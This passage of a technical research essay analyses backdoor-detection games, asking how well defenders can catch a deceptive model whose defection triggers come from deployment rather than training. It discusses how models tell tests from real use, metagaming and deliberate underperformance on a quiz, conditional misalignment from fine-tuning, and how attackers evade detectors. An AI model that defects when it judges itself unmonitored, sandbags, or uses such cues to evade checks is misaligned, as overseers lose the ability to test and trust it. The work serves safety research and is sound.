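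A model that defects on signs of deployment needs much more than a good AUROC. With ε at 10⁻⁹, it can mistake training for deployment on at most one training input in a billion. Suppose it gives each input a single score for how much it looks like deployment, and the scores follow bell curves of equal width in training and deployment. An AUROC of 0.89 then puts the centres of the curves about 1.7 standard deviations apart. If only one training input in a billion scores above the model's cutoff, about one deployment input in 100,000 does. The model would therefore defect only occasionally, on inputs that are about 10,000 times as probable in deployment as in training. This result depends on the shape of the curves, and a model with one decisive cue could do far better.

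Current models seem to err towards suspecting a test. On a subset of the benchmarks, the newest models from the three commercial families gave test transcripts an average score above 0.83. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues used two questions to have six models judge real coding sessions, and the models called the sessions tests in about half their answers. A deceptive model with this bias would rarely defect during a test, but it would also miss many of its chances to defect in deployment.

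The cues may have little to do with whether anyone is checking the model's work. In the same comparison, which model had written the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, and all six judges rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like deployment. Judgements also depend on how the question is worded. On transcripts from two benchmarks of programming and professional tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never called the work a test when Li and colleagues asked about its motivation, but did so more than 89% of the time when they asked about its origin. It isn't obvious which of these judgements, if either, a deceptive model would act on.

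Li and colleagues treat models' answers to direct questions as an upper bound on what the models notice unprompted. This holds only if the models answer honestly, which the researchers say nobody has tested. Their deployment transcripts come from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

### Deployment cues when training becomes realistic

Developers can remove some of these cues. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) studies models with fewer than 14 billion parameters and finds that the smaller ones react to a few telltale tokens. Models close to 12 billion parameters reason more about the situation and recall more benchmarks. A procedure aimed at such cues flipped the models' behaviour on about 71% of 200 prompts that they had strongly taken for tests. Developers can easily delete telltale phrases, but they would have to replace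 a scenario that makes sense only as a test.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use real conversations instead of an artificial scenario. They cut off ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model after a user's message and have a new model write the next reply. The new models classified these replays as tests about as often as real traffic, and much less often than traditional evaluations. If developers used conversations like these in training, the presence of a real user would become a common event under D, so a model could not safely use it alone as a trigger.

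Tools are harder to imitate because their outputs depend on outside conditions that change over time. Williams and colleagues call realistic tool responses a central challenge, and most of their experiments leave out programming traffic and conversations with attached files. Replayed chats may also be imperfect, since the earlier replies come from a different model. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the last messages in real conversations, and the original model's identity still accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in scores. For now, a set of live tools with mutually consistent results seems a more plausible trigger than the presence of a human user.

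### Situations that training never offered

Training would still miss some triggers, no matter how realistic it became. Hilton gives the example of hash functions, which turn any input into a string of bits that is quick to compute but hard to control. A model could easily check whether an input hashes to a long run of zeros, but testers might have no quick way to find such an input.

If the bits behave like coin flips, a run of 30 zeros has probability about 10⁻⁹, so a billion training inputs would contain about one on average. A run of 80 zeros has probability about 10⁻²⁴, so the training data would almost certainly contain none. In both cases, the inputs that satisfy the check may lie inside the support of D. But anyone who found one, however much computing that took, could send it to the model every day.

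ARC lists a related variant of the game in which the attacker may choose any trigger that satisfies a formal condition. That condition takes a lot of computation to check, whereas a hash takes little to check but a lot to satisfy. Both replace the random draw with a restriction on the trigger, and neither requires the trigger to be typical of D.

A new situation may also lead a model to defect even if it gives no evidence about whether training is over. During Hilton's talk, an audience member brought up ice cream. People like it, but nobody could have predicted this, least of all that it would have to be frozen. Similarly, a model might meet an option that no training environment offered and prefer it to cooperating. The model would not need to have hidden anything during training, and its developers could not list the option beforehand. This kind of trigger best fits ARC's term "out-of-distribution",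 in the strict sense of lying outside the support of D.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Experiments can show whether training creates triggers that its data did not contain, even though no experiment can present a model with an opportunity that nobody has thought of. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) find in *Conditional misalignment* that training does create such triggers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. They then asked the model eight general questions, 100 times each, and a sea-themed version of each.

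The model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 1.4% of the time when asked to choose historical figures for a seafood dinner party. None of these three prompts is a request for a recipe, and nobody had designed them as triggers during training.

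In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with harmless chat. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a system prompt told it to format its reply as a Python string, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. When the researchers instead trained on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour, prompts with code-related cues still produced misaligned answers.

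They also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add to the bad training examples an instruction that presents the behaviour as acceptable, so that the model doesn't generalise from it. The instruction itself became a trigger, as did other instructions of similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the training examples came from the model itself or included written-out reasoning.

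These models are not valid backdoored functions if D is the training mixture. The recipe model differs from a clean one on every fish dish, and fish dishes make up 20% of D. It comes closer to being valid if D is the set of general questions, but finding no misaligned answers in 800 is still compatible with a rate of about 0.4%, far above an ε of 10⁻⁹. The bad behaviour also came from bad examples, whereas a deceptive model's training might contain none. The experiments do show that training can extend a behaviour to inputs absent from the training data, in ways its designers did not choose.

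Backdoors that respond to an exact string may generalise less to other inputs. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a model trained to return the verdict "benign" when its input cited one numbered section of an internet standard. The researchers expected the model to learn a general rule and respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, because they thought a small set of added weights could store that rule more easily than a sequence of eight tokens. They tested 42 prefixes, including other standards, other section numbers and changes of case or punctuation. The results contradicted the general rule and suggested a narrower one.

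### The case for ordinary triggers

One can object that the argument so far measures novelty only by the text of the input. A model converts text into internal numerical states, and two texts with little in common may produce similar states. The questions about fishing trips were new to the recipe model as text, but they may have been close to fish recipes in the internal features that governed its behaviour.

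*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives some direct evidence of such features. It describes linear probes trained to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in six models with public weights. Each probe computes a weighted sum of a model's internal values, and the best layer gave an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. If a model represents its situation by a sum like this, an unprecedented deployment may produce a value that ordinary training inputs have already produced. But an AUROC just above 0.7 is a weak separation, and a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

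A model's belief about its situation seems to affect its behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of a test makes covert harmful behaviour more frequent, and that adding awareness makes it less frequent. This suggests that the belief is closer to the real trigger than any particular feature of the text. Many different inputs, including quite ordinary ones, might produce the same belief.

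*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, describes one way this could happen. It uses "metagaming" for reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the story of the task. A model might behave well mainly because it believes that someone is monitoring it, and then misbehave whenever it concludes, rightly or wrongly, that nobody is. The post suggests that if a request comes in a setting with sensitive data, the model might infer that nobody keeps its logs. Such a request could easily have appeared in training.

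Their experiments also show that a small change in the wording of the input can change the model's reasoning. In one version of a scenario, they told the model that scoring above a threshold on a quiz would block its deployment, and in the other, that scoring below it would. The share of samples in which the model reasoned about being in a test rose significantly over training only in the first version, where it had a reason to underperform. The two prompts are nearly identical, so a novelty detector would probably not treat them differently.

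Across a wider set of alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over a part of its training that included no alignment tasks. But beliefs about oversight don't reliably determine behaviour. In a scenario about falsifying logs, a late version of the model metagamed in 54.9% of samples and still took the misaligned action in 95.2%.

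Metagaming also occurs in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, and in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of its internal coding traffic. If training inputs produced it as often as ChatGPT traffic does, a model that defected whenever it metagamed would exceed an ε of 10⁻⁹ by a factor of 300,000. To stay within that limit, the model would have to defect only on a much more specific belief, such as near certainty that it is deployed and unmonitored. None of the confirmed cases showed any awareness of being in deployment. Ordinary inputs therefore make models think about oversight, but this is not evidence that they produce the belief that defection would need.

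If ordinary inputs occasionally produced that belief, the trigger would lie inside the support of D. It would still not be a random draw from D, because it would always come from the small set of inputs, at most a fraction ε of training, on which the belief leads to defection.

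## How fast the guarantee fails when triggers come from elsewhere

Suppose that the trigger and the innocent input both come from Q. The backdoored function f* must still agree with f on all but a fraction ε of D, and the defender still samples from D. The attacker picks Q, D and f before the trigger is drawn. The trigger and the innocent input are equally novel, so a defender gains nothing by flagging unfamiliar inputs.

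Christiano and colleagues did not analyse this version of the game, but their definitions and proof are enough to work out much of what happens in it. Except where credited to other work, the bounds and attacks below are short derivations from those definitions and that proof, not published theorems.

### The cost of a bounded density ratio

The voting defence can miss a trigger because too many of its samples are contaminated or because its predictions are wrong even with clean samples. Drawing the trigger from Q does not affect contamination, since the samples still come from D.

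It does affect the predictions. Let p(x) be the probability that the predictor mislabels x when it has a clean sample. The original proof shows that p averages at most d/m over inputs from D. If no set of inputs is more than w times as probable under Q as under D, then

average of p under Q ≤ w × average of p under D ≤ wd/m.

The rest of the proof is the same, with wd/m in place of d/m. By Markov's inequality, the defender misses at most a fraction 4wd/m of triggers and raises false alarms on at most a fraction 2wd/m of innocent pairs. The overall loss rate is therefore at most 3wd/m, which is less than 15wdε. By the same argument, the bound for the Boltzmann strategy is multiplied by w.

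This use of the density ratio is standard. *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios* (Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) calls it a change of measure, and *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) describes the resulting guarantee as folklore.

A shift of size w has the same effect on the defender's guarantee as multiplying ε by w. With d = 10⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, the bound on the loss rate is 1.5% when Q equals D and 15% when w is 10. Random guessing has a better guarantee once w exceeds 33, and when w is 100 the bound is 150%, which guarantees nothing.

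### An attack that matches the bound

A small change to the attack from the original theorem shows that the factor of w in the bound is necessary. Suppose the class can label some d inputs in every possible way. Let D put probability 1 − η on one of them, s, and spread η evenly over the other d − 1. Let Q be uniform on those others. The attacker sets f to 0 at s, labels the rest at random, and makes f* by flipping only the label of x*.

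This f* is valid as long as η/(d − 1) is at most ε. As before, a random labelling with one label flipped is still a random labelling, so the defender cannot distinguish innocent pairs from backdoored ones and can only guess. Each input other than s is 1/η times as probable under Q as under D, so setting η to its largest permitted value, (d − 1)ε, gives w = 1/((d − 1)ε). The defender can therefore do no better than chance once w reaches about 1/(dε).

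In the earlier example with ten inputs and ε = 0.05, the defender could win 77.5% of games. If Q is instead uniform over the nine inputs other than s, w is only 2.2 and the defender wins 50%.

For smaller shifts, the attacker can leave some of Q's probability on s. If Q gives the other inputs a total probability of w(d − 1)ε, the defender wins whenever the input is s and guesses otherwise, so the loss rate is w(d − 1)ε/2. Both halves of the original theorem therefore hold with wdε in place of dε. The figures below are for d = 10⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹.

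| w | Defender loses at most | Some attacker can force a loss rate of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 15% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 50% (guess) | 5% |
| 1,000 | 50% (guess) | 50% |

The attack succeeds even if the defender knows D and Q exactly, because the two kinds of pair have the same distribution. The table gives the worst case for each w. A Q with a large w can do less harm if it puts its extra probability on inputs where the predictor does well.

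### Why more data does not help

In ordinary learning, the usual remedy for a bounded shift is a larger sample. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) proves that if the density ratio is finite, an efficiently learnable problem can still be learned from a polynomial number of examples, though it may need orders of magnitude more than it would without the shift.

The defender in the backdoor game cannot use this remedy, because the labels come from a function that may be backdoored. If f* uses its full allowance of ε, a sample ten times the usual size of 1/(5ε) contains two contaminated inputs on average and at least one about 86% of the time. The proof then fails, because it requires most samples to contain no contaminated inputs.

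Another remedy is importance reweighting, which Liu and colleagues describe as multiplying the loss on each training example by the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in training. A defender who knew these ratios could do something similar by selectively discarding samples from D so that the rest follow Q. Each remaining sample would then be contaminated with probability up to wε instead of ε, because the inputs on which f and f* differ may be among those the defender keeps most often. The defender could safely use only about 1/(5wε) samples per vote, and the bound would again be 15wdε.

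The ratios are also hard to estimate. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that a small error in an input's estimated training probability can cause a large error in the ratio. Its algorithms still need the ratio to be reasonably bounded for most training inputs. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that reweighting cannot be applied if the training data do not cover the deployment inputs at all, because there is nothing to reweight.

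### A bit that is always 0 in training

Outside the support of D, no finite w exists, and the guarantee can fail completely even when ε is zero. This can happen with parity functions, each of which returns 1 if an odd number of bits in a fixed subset of the input are 1. Suppose one input bit is a deployment bit, which is always 0 under D and always 1 under Q, and the other bits are uniformly random under both.

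If f is the parity of the first and third bits, the attacker can let f* be the parity of the first bit, the third bit and the deployment bit. The two functions agree on every input from D, because the deployment bit is 0 there and adding a 0 doesn't change the parity. They disagree on every input from Q, where the deployment bit is 1.

To keep the defender from recognising f*, the attacker picks the set of bits for f at random, including the deployment bit half the time. They then form f* by adding the deployment bit to that set if it is missing and removing it otherwise. Since f* is also a random parity function, the defender has to guess.

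If D stayed the same but the trigger were drawn from D instead of Q, the attacker would have no valid f*. Two parity functions that use different ordinary bits disagree on exactly half of D, so for any ε below one half, f* would have to use the same ordinary bits as f. It would then agree with f on all of D, including x*, and so would not be valid. The defender would therefore win every game by accepting, whereas with triggers from Q its chance of winning is one half.

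Relearning f fails here because no sample from D gives any information about the deployment bit. Enough samples will reveal which ordinary bits f′ uses, but the samples fit equally well whether or not f′ also uses the deployment bit, so every vote depends on how the learner happens to break the tie.

The VC dimension no longer helps either. A small d means that the class can produce few labellings, so the labels on a sample are strong evidence about the labels of further inputs from the same distribution. But a small d does not limit how far two functions can differ on inputs that have zero probability under D. A class containing only the function that always returns 0 and the function that returns the deployment bit has a VC dimension of 1, yet the attacker can use it in the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, makes the general point that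 perfect behaviour on the training support need not constrain behaviour in deployment.

A defender who rejects every function that uses the deployment bit will succeed if f never uses it, but will raise false alarms if f does. The game allows f to be any function in the class, and a cooperative model may have good reasons to respond to signs of deployment. If the bit indicates that the year is 2032, for example, the model should answer questions about the date differently.

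A learner's bias may also help the defender, but only against some attackers. Kalavasis and colleagues describe work by Abbe, Bengio, Lotfi and Rizk showing that some simple models, trained by gradient descent with part of the input space hidden, tend towards the lowest-degree function that fits the data. A parity function relearned with this bias would leave out the deployment bit. The defender would then catch attackers who add the bit to f but not those who remove it, so the attacker, who knows the method, would always remove it.

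### Choosing Q includes choosing the trigger

If Q is unrestricted, the attacker can put all of Q's probability on a single input t, so that t is the trigger in every game. The original game ruled this out, but now t only needs to have probability at most ε under D.

If Q is unrestricted, no defence works for a class that contains two functions g and h that agree on some input u and differ on another input t. The attacker chooses a D that produces only u, tosses a coin to decide which of g and h is f, and uses the other as f*. When the defender receives g and t, the pair is equally likely to be innocent or backdoored. This argument applies even to the class of marking functions, for which the standard game was easy for the defender. A useful guarantee must therefore restrict Q, or restrict the class in relation to D and Q.

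The density ratio bound is one such restriction, but it is a poor fit for the triggers of an already trained model. Every such trigger lies in E, the set where the model differs from the cooperative one. Since E has probability at most ε under D, w is at least 1/ε. For ε = 10⁻⁹, w is at least a billion, while the guarantee for d = 10⁶ is already worse than guessing when w is 34. The bound can apply only if one averages over the places where training might have put E.

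Even then, w may be too large. The earlier calculation for a model that defects on signs of deployment involved inputs about 10,000 times as probable in deployment as in training. With w = 10,000, ε would have to fall from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹³ to return the loss rate to 1.5%.

### Measuring only the differences that a class can express

The density ratio compares Q and D on every possible set of inputs. This is often stricter than necessary, because the only relevant sets are those on which two functions in the class can disagree.

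Suppose D is uniform on the even numbers up to 1,000, Q is uniform on the odd ones, and the class consists of cutoff functions. The supports do not overlap, so w is infinite. But two cutoff functions disagree on a run of consecutive numbers, and the counts of odd and even numbers in any such run differ by at most one. The run's probabilities under Q and D therefore differ by at most 1/500. With ε = 0.01, f* can differ from f on at most five even numbers and hence on at most six odd ones, so an attacker gains very little by moving the trigger to the odd numbers.

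Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) developed a measure based on this idea, the HΔH-divergence, in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Each pair of functions in the class has a probability of disagreeing under D and another under Q. Δ is the largest difference between these two probabilities over all pairs, and the HΔH-divergence is twice Δ.

In the backdoor game, suppose the defender relearns functions from the class, and those learned from clean samples differ from f with probability e on average under D. Under Q, this average is at most e + Δ. The voting argument then bounds the defender's loss rate by about 3(e + Δ), so a Δ of 0.01 would raise the bound by about three percentage points. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) observes similarly that when some function in the class fits perfectly, a learner with a small error tolerates a shift of about the same size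 as that error, by this kind of measure.

The defender can estimate Δ from unlabelled samples of D and Q. But if d is a million, the formula that Ben-David and colleagues give would require trillions of inputs from each distribution to estimate Δ to within 0.01.

For language models, Δ is probably large. In the deployment-bit example it is 1, the highest possible value. If a class contains both f and a version of f that reverses its answer whenever some classifier labels the input "deployment", Δ is at least the difference between how often the classifier does so under Q and under D. The best model in the study by Li and colleagues distinguished real use from tests well enough to imply a difference of at least 0.53 at some cutoff. If training inputs resembled those tests, the bound of 3(e + Δ) would exceed 1.

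In the general theory, a learner's error in deployment can also exceed its error in training because no single function in the class has low error in both. This problem doesn't arise in the backdoor game, because f belongs to the class and is correct everywhere by definition. The right answer for a given input is also the same in training and deployment, as the covariate shift assumption requires.

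*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm without labelled deployment examples can rely on covariate shift and a good common predictor from a small class alone. The two distributions must also be close, in the sense of Δ. The deployment bit is a simple example of the failure that can occur when they are not.

Having training and deployment data close together isn't enough either if no predictor available to the learner does well on both. In one of their examples, the training points and deployment points alternate along a line, with every training point labelled 0 and every deployment point labelled 1. A learner restricted to cutoff functions fits the training data perfectly by always answering 0, and is then wrong on every deployment point.

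Even under stronger assumptions, the learner may still need too much data. Ben-David and Urner find in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number of samples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even with very strong assumptions about the two distributions and a small class that contains a perfect function. That set is enormous for language models. Some theories of learning under shift avoid such results by letting the learner abstain, but the defender in this game must always answer.

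### Classes that extrapolate

The largest probability under Q with which two functions in a class can disagree, if they disagree with probability at most ε under D, determines whether the class escapes. This quantity, M(ε), is a version of what *Help Me Help You* (2024) calls the weak modulus of transfer, the largest deployment error among functions whose training error is at most ε.

If M(ε) is large, the attacker can choose two functions that reach it and toss a coin to decide which is f. The defender can then only guess on the inputs where they differ, so the loss rate is at least M(ε)/2. The loss rate is at most about 3M(e) if functions relearned from clean samples almost always have error at most e under D. For a class of VC dimension d, e is about dε, up to a logarithmic factor. Defence therefore remains possible for any w if functions that nearly agree on D must also nearly agree on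 Q.

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines a related quantity for language models, the largest error that a model fitting the training support perfectly can make on a text within a given distance of that support. At distance zero, this error is zero. For the parity functions, changing the deployment bit is enough to take it from zero to complete failure.

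The guarantee can hold up much better for smooth functions. Christiano and colleagues suggest a version of the game for real-valued functions, in which f* and f must differ by at least 1 at the trigger and the average of (f* − f)² under D must be at most ε. Suppose each input has a score b for how much it looks like deployment, and b is uniform between 0 and 0.01 under D and between 0 and 1 under Q. Then 99% of Q lies outside the support of D. Let each class contain the constant multiples of a single power of b, and let ε be 10⁻⁹.

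| Functions in the class | Largest difference between f and f* at b = 1 | Triggers with a valid f* |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of b | 0.0055 | none |
| Multiples of b² | 0.71 | none |
| Multiples of b³ | 84 | 77% |

In the first two classes, any difference large enough to matter in deployment would exceed the limit in training. The third class allows functions so flat near zero that they can differ greatly in deployment and still stay within that limit. Each class has just one adjustable coefficient, so whether this can happen depends on the shape of the functions, not the number of parameters.

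Kalavasis and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for polynomials, assuming that Q is log-concave, as bell curves and uniform distributions on convex regions are. Let r be the density ratio in the opposite direction, so that no set is more than r times as probable under D as under Q. For two polynomials of degree k, the average squared difference under Q is at most r^(2k) times that under D, multiplied by a constant that depends only on k. In the table r is 100, so the factor r^(2k) is 10⁴ for degree 1, 10⁸ for degree 2 and 10¹² for degree 3.

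If r is finite, Q can put most of its probability where D has none, as long as D isn't concentrated too tightly. If b were always exactly 0 in training, r would be infinite. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that learners of holomorphic functions, which have convergent power series, can also generalise beyond the training support. The method requires an estimate of where the new inputs will lie.

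One small experiment by Kalavasis and colleagues is enough to show that neural networks do not share this property in general. They fitted a polynomial of degree 20 and a six-layer neural network to the same smooth function of two variables, using points from a small rectangle. Outside the rectangle, the polynomial still matched the function over a significant area, while the network failed completely.

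Low-degree polynomials can also fail when their inputs are bits. Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of a function that depends on a single bit which, like the deployment bit, never varies in the training data. They show that near agreement in training carries over to the full set of inputs if every bit has low enough influence on the difference between the two functions, meaning that flipping any one bit rarely changes the difference.

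A backdoor that responds to one decisive sign of deployment has the highest possible influence. A class of functions can therefore avoid this failure through low influence only if it excludes such backdoors, and a large neural network can easily compute a function that checks for a single sign. Training might still avoid these functions, but a guarantee based on that would need a theory of which functions training selects. The game doesn't include such a theory, because it lets the attacker pick any function in the class.

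## Detecting the trigger as an unfamiliar input

Moving the trigger away from D has only hurt the defender so far, because the innocent inputs were moved away from D too. Suppose instead that triggers come from Q while innocent inputs still come from D. A novelty detector can then use the input itself as a clue, without examining the function.

### What the input alone reveals

If the defender knows D and Q exactly, the best rule based on the input alone is to reject any input that is more probable under Q than under D. Let A be the set of these inputs. The rule catches a trigger with probability Q(A) and wrongly rejects an innocent input with probability D(A). Since the coin makes the two cases equally likely, the defender wins with probability

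½Q(A) + ½(1 − D(A)) = ½ + ½(Q(A) − D(A)).

No set gives a larger difference between Q and D than A, so Q(A) − D(A) is the total variation distance, and the defender wins with probability 1/2 + TV(D, Q)/2. In the earlier example of a moderate shift, the defender rejects only input c. This catches half of the triggers but also rejects a fifth of the innocent inputs, so the defender wins 65% of games. The formula gives 1/2 when Q equals D and 1 when their supports are disjoint. The defender therefore wins every game when only triggers have the deployment bit, although it could only guess when innocent inputs had the bit too.

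The attack that forced a loss rate of 50% at w = 1,000 also stops working. It put all of Q on inputs with a total probability of 0.1% under D. A defender who rejects these inputs catches every trigger and loses 0.05% of games.

Novelty detection and voting can also each catch triggers that the other misses. Suppose d = 10⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, and the defender rejects every input that is at least seven times as probable under Q as under D, then applies the voting defence to the rest. The rejected inputs have a total probability of at most 1/7 under D, because their probability under Q cannot exceed 1. Voting may add another 1%, so false alarms affect at most 15.3% of innocent inputs. On the remaining inputs the density ratio is below seven, so the bound on missed triggers rises from 2% to 14%. The defender therefore loses less than 15% of games, whatever Q is. If ε is 10⁻¹¹ and the cutoff is 70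 instead of seven, the bound on games lost falls to about 1.4%.

This guarantee, like those in the previous section, is a short derivation from the original proof, not a published theorem. It holds without a limit on w, but the defender must know how probable each input is under D and Q, and innocent inputs must keep coming from D.

### When samples do not show which inputs are ordinary

A defender usually has samples from D instead of D itself. Let D be uniform over a random half of all n-bit strings, and let triggers come uniformly from the other half. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, so a defender who knew the two halves would win every game.

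A defender with k samples can recognise an innocent input only if it is among them. The best policy is to accept the strings in the sample and reject all others. This catches every trigger but accepts an innocent input with probability at most k/2ⁿ⁻¹, so the defender wins with probability at most 1/2 + k/2ⁿ. With 10-bit strings and 100 samples, this bound is 59.8%. With 100-bit strings, even the 400 billion samples that the voting defence used to judge one input would raise the chance of winning above one half by less than 10⁻¹⁸.

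A random half has no pattern, so seeing some of its members gives no information about the others. Real inputs do have patterns, and a practical novelty detector has to assume something about them, such as that ordinary inputs lie close together by some measure. Two bodies of theory address how much it has to assume.

### A model in which backdoored samples have their own distribution

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, give backdoored samples a distribution of their own from the start. A sample in their model is an input together with its label. The attacker may replace each training sample, with some fixed probability, by a draw from a backdoor distribution. The total variation distance between this distribution and the clean one must be at least 1 − β. The defender has to say whether the attacker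 did this, and Pichler and colleagues consider four types of detector, each with different information:

- Type 0 has the trained model and some extra clean samples.
- Type 1 has the training data and some extra clean samples.
- Type 2 has the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly.
- Type 3 has the training data and knows both distributions exactly.

Each type can do at least as well as the one before it, because it can get the information it lacks by training the model or drawing clean samples. For Type 3, the lowest possible error is one half minus half the total variation distance between clean and backdoored training sets. This is the earlier formula applied to a whole training set instead of a single input.

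A Type 2 detector isn't given the backdoor distribution. Pichler and colleagues prove that without it, no Type 2 detector can guarantee an error below one half if there are infinitely many possible samples and β is above zero. Type 0 and Type 1 detectors have less information, so they can't guarantee this either.

For the proof, let the clean distribution be uniform over K samples. The attacker picks a random list of at most βK of them and draws all backdoored samples from the list. To someone who doesn't know the list, each backdoored sample looks like a uniform draw from all K. The only clue is that samples from a short list repeat more often, but repeats are rare unless the training set is large compared with the square root of the list's length. For a training set of any fixed size, the clue disappears as K grows.

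The same argument gives a minimum training set size when K is finite. The next table shows this minimum for an error of 10% with β = 0.001.

| Data set | Possible samples | Training samples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | about 10⁶ | 10 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | over 10¹³ | 10⁵ |
| Adult (census records) | over 10²¹ | 10⁹ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 256⁷⁸⁴ | 10⁹⁴² |
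| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 256³⁰⁷² | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |

MNIST has 60,000 training images. But the calculation treats every grid of pixel values as an unrelated symbol, and the worst-case backdoor is a random list of such grids. A trigger like a Post-it note on a stop sign is much more regular than a random list. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can succeed in particular cases and conclude that a detector must assume something about the attacker or the data.

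One example shows how an attacker can evade a known detector. The detector projects each training sample onto a fixed direction and tests whether the resulting numbers follow the distribution expected of clean data. The attacker flips a sample's label and shifts its input just enough to leave the distribution of these numbers unchanged. In a run with 150 training samples and a backdoor probability of one half, the test did not flag the data.

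The impossibility result has an exception when β is zero, so that the supports are disjoint. A Type 2 detector knows the clean distribution, so it can then look for a training sample that this distribution could never produce. If the attacker replaces 1% of 1,000 samples on average, the training set contains at least one such sample more than 99.99% of the time. The two random halves are also disjoint, but a Type 1 detector with a limited number of clean samples couldn't tell them apart.

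### Detecting a single backdoored sample

Pichler and colleagues extend the result to the run-time problem, in which the defender must decide whether one additional sample is backdoored. Suppose, as in the backdoor game, that a clean model with a clean sample and a backdoored model with a backdoored sample are equally likely. If there are infinitely many possible samples, the defender again cannot guarantee an error below one half, even with the training data and exact knowledge of the clean distribution. The proof treats the additional sample as one more member of a training set that is either entirely clean or entirely backdoored.

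This is consistent with the theorem of Christiano and colleagues because the two attackers work under different limits. In the backdoor game, the class of functions and a small enough ε restrict the attacker so much that the defender can win even though the trigger and the innocent input have the same distribution. Pichler and colleagues impose no such limits on the trained model. Their defender depends on a difference between the two distributions of samples, and the attacker may choose one that the defender cannot recognise.

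They also connect their model to the general theory of novelty detection. Clean samples can replace exact knowledge of both distributions, with an arbitrarily small increase in error, if and only if novelty detection is learnable for the distributions in question.

### When novelty is learnable

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies when this condition holds. The learner is trained only on ordinary data and must then classify a mixture of ordinary and novel inputs. Novelty detection is learnable if, as the sample grows, the learner's error approaches the lowest error that any function in its class can achieve, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of distributions.

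If every pair is permitted, this is impossible for any class that offers a real choice of what to flag, because some pairs overlap. When a pair overlaps, the best rule depends on how common novel inputs are, and ordinary data contain no information about that. For example, input c from the moderate shift has probability 0.20 under D and 0.50 under Q. A detector should flag c if half of all inputs are novel, but accept it if one in a thousand is, because almost every occurrence of c is then ordinary.

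Fang and colleagues prove that, even when the supports are disjoint, detection is unlearnable if the class of functions has a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input and places no limit on how many inputs a function may accept. Roughly, such a class cannot represent every possible boundary, so for some pairs of distributions no single function is best for both the ordinary and the novel inputs.

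A similar result covers detectors that rank inputs by a score and are judged by AUROC. Under mild conditions, it applies once the number of possible inputs reaches (28d + 14) log(14d + 7), where d is the VC dimension of the pairwise comparisons of inputs that the scores allow. For d = 10⁶, that is about 460 million inputs, fewer than the number of 30-bit strings. As with the deployment bit, a small VC dimension does not help outside the distribution the samples came from.

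Fang and colleagues also find that a large enough neural network can learn detection when the supports are disjoint and the number of possible inputs is finite. Texts up to a fixed length formally meet the finiteness condition. The two random halves meet it too, but there the learner would need to see a large part of all 2ⁿ strings, so learnability in this sense can require more data than anyone could collect.

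Another condition applies when only finitely many ordinary distributions are possible. For each ordinary distribution, the class must contain a single function that is nearly the best on that distribution and on every novel distribution that may accompany it. Fang and colleagues call this condition compatibility and show that it is necessary and sufficient if the inputs lie in a bounded region. The learner's excess error then falls almost as fast as one over the square root of the sample size.

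A further result assumes that an even mixture of ordinary and novel inputs covers the input space roughly uniformly. It also assumes that the function class has finite dimension and contains a function that perfectly separates the two kinds of input. Novel inputs then fill the space that ordinary ones leave empty, so a learner can look for a function that accepts its ordinary samples and flags as much of the remaining space as possible. An attacker who always uses the same few triggers violates the uniformity assumption, because the mixture then leaves most of the space outside D empty.

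Detection is most promising for far novelty, where a gap separates novel inputs from ordinary ones. Given enough data and suitable conditions, comparing each input with its nearest neighbours among the samples can then identify the novel ones. In near novelty, novel inputs resemble ordinary ones and the two may overlap. Fang and colleagues call the feasibility of detection in this case an open question. A request that looks normal except for one subtle sign of deployment would be an example of near novelty.

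### Harmless novelty in deployment

Even a perfect novelty detector raises false alarms if users send harmless inputs that are also novel. Suppose a million inputs arrive, 5% of them are novel, and one of the novel inputs is a trigger. The detector flags 50,000 inputs, of which 49,999 are false alarms. Checking them all at a minute each would take more than 800 hours, and refusing to answer them would mean turning away 5% of requests.

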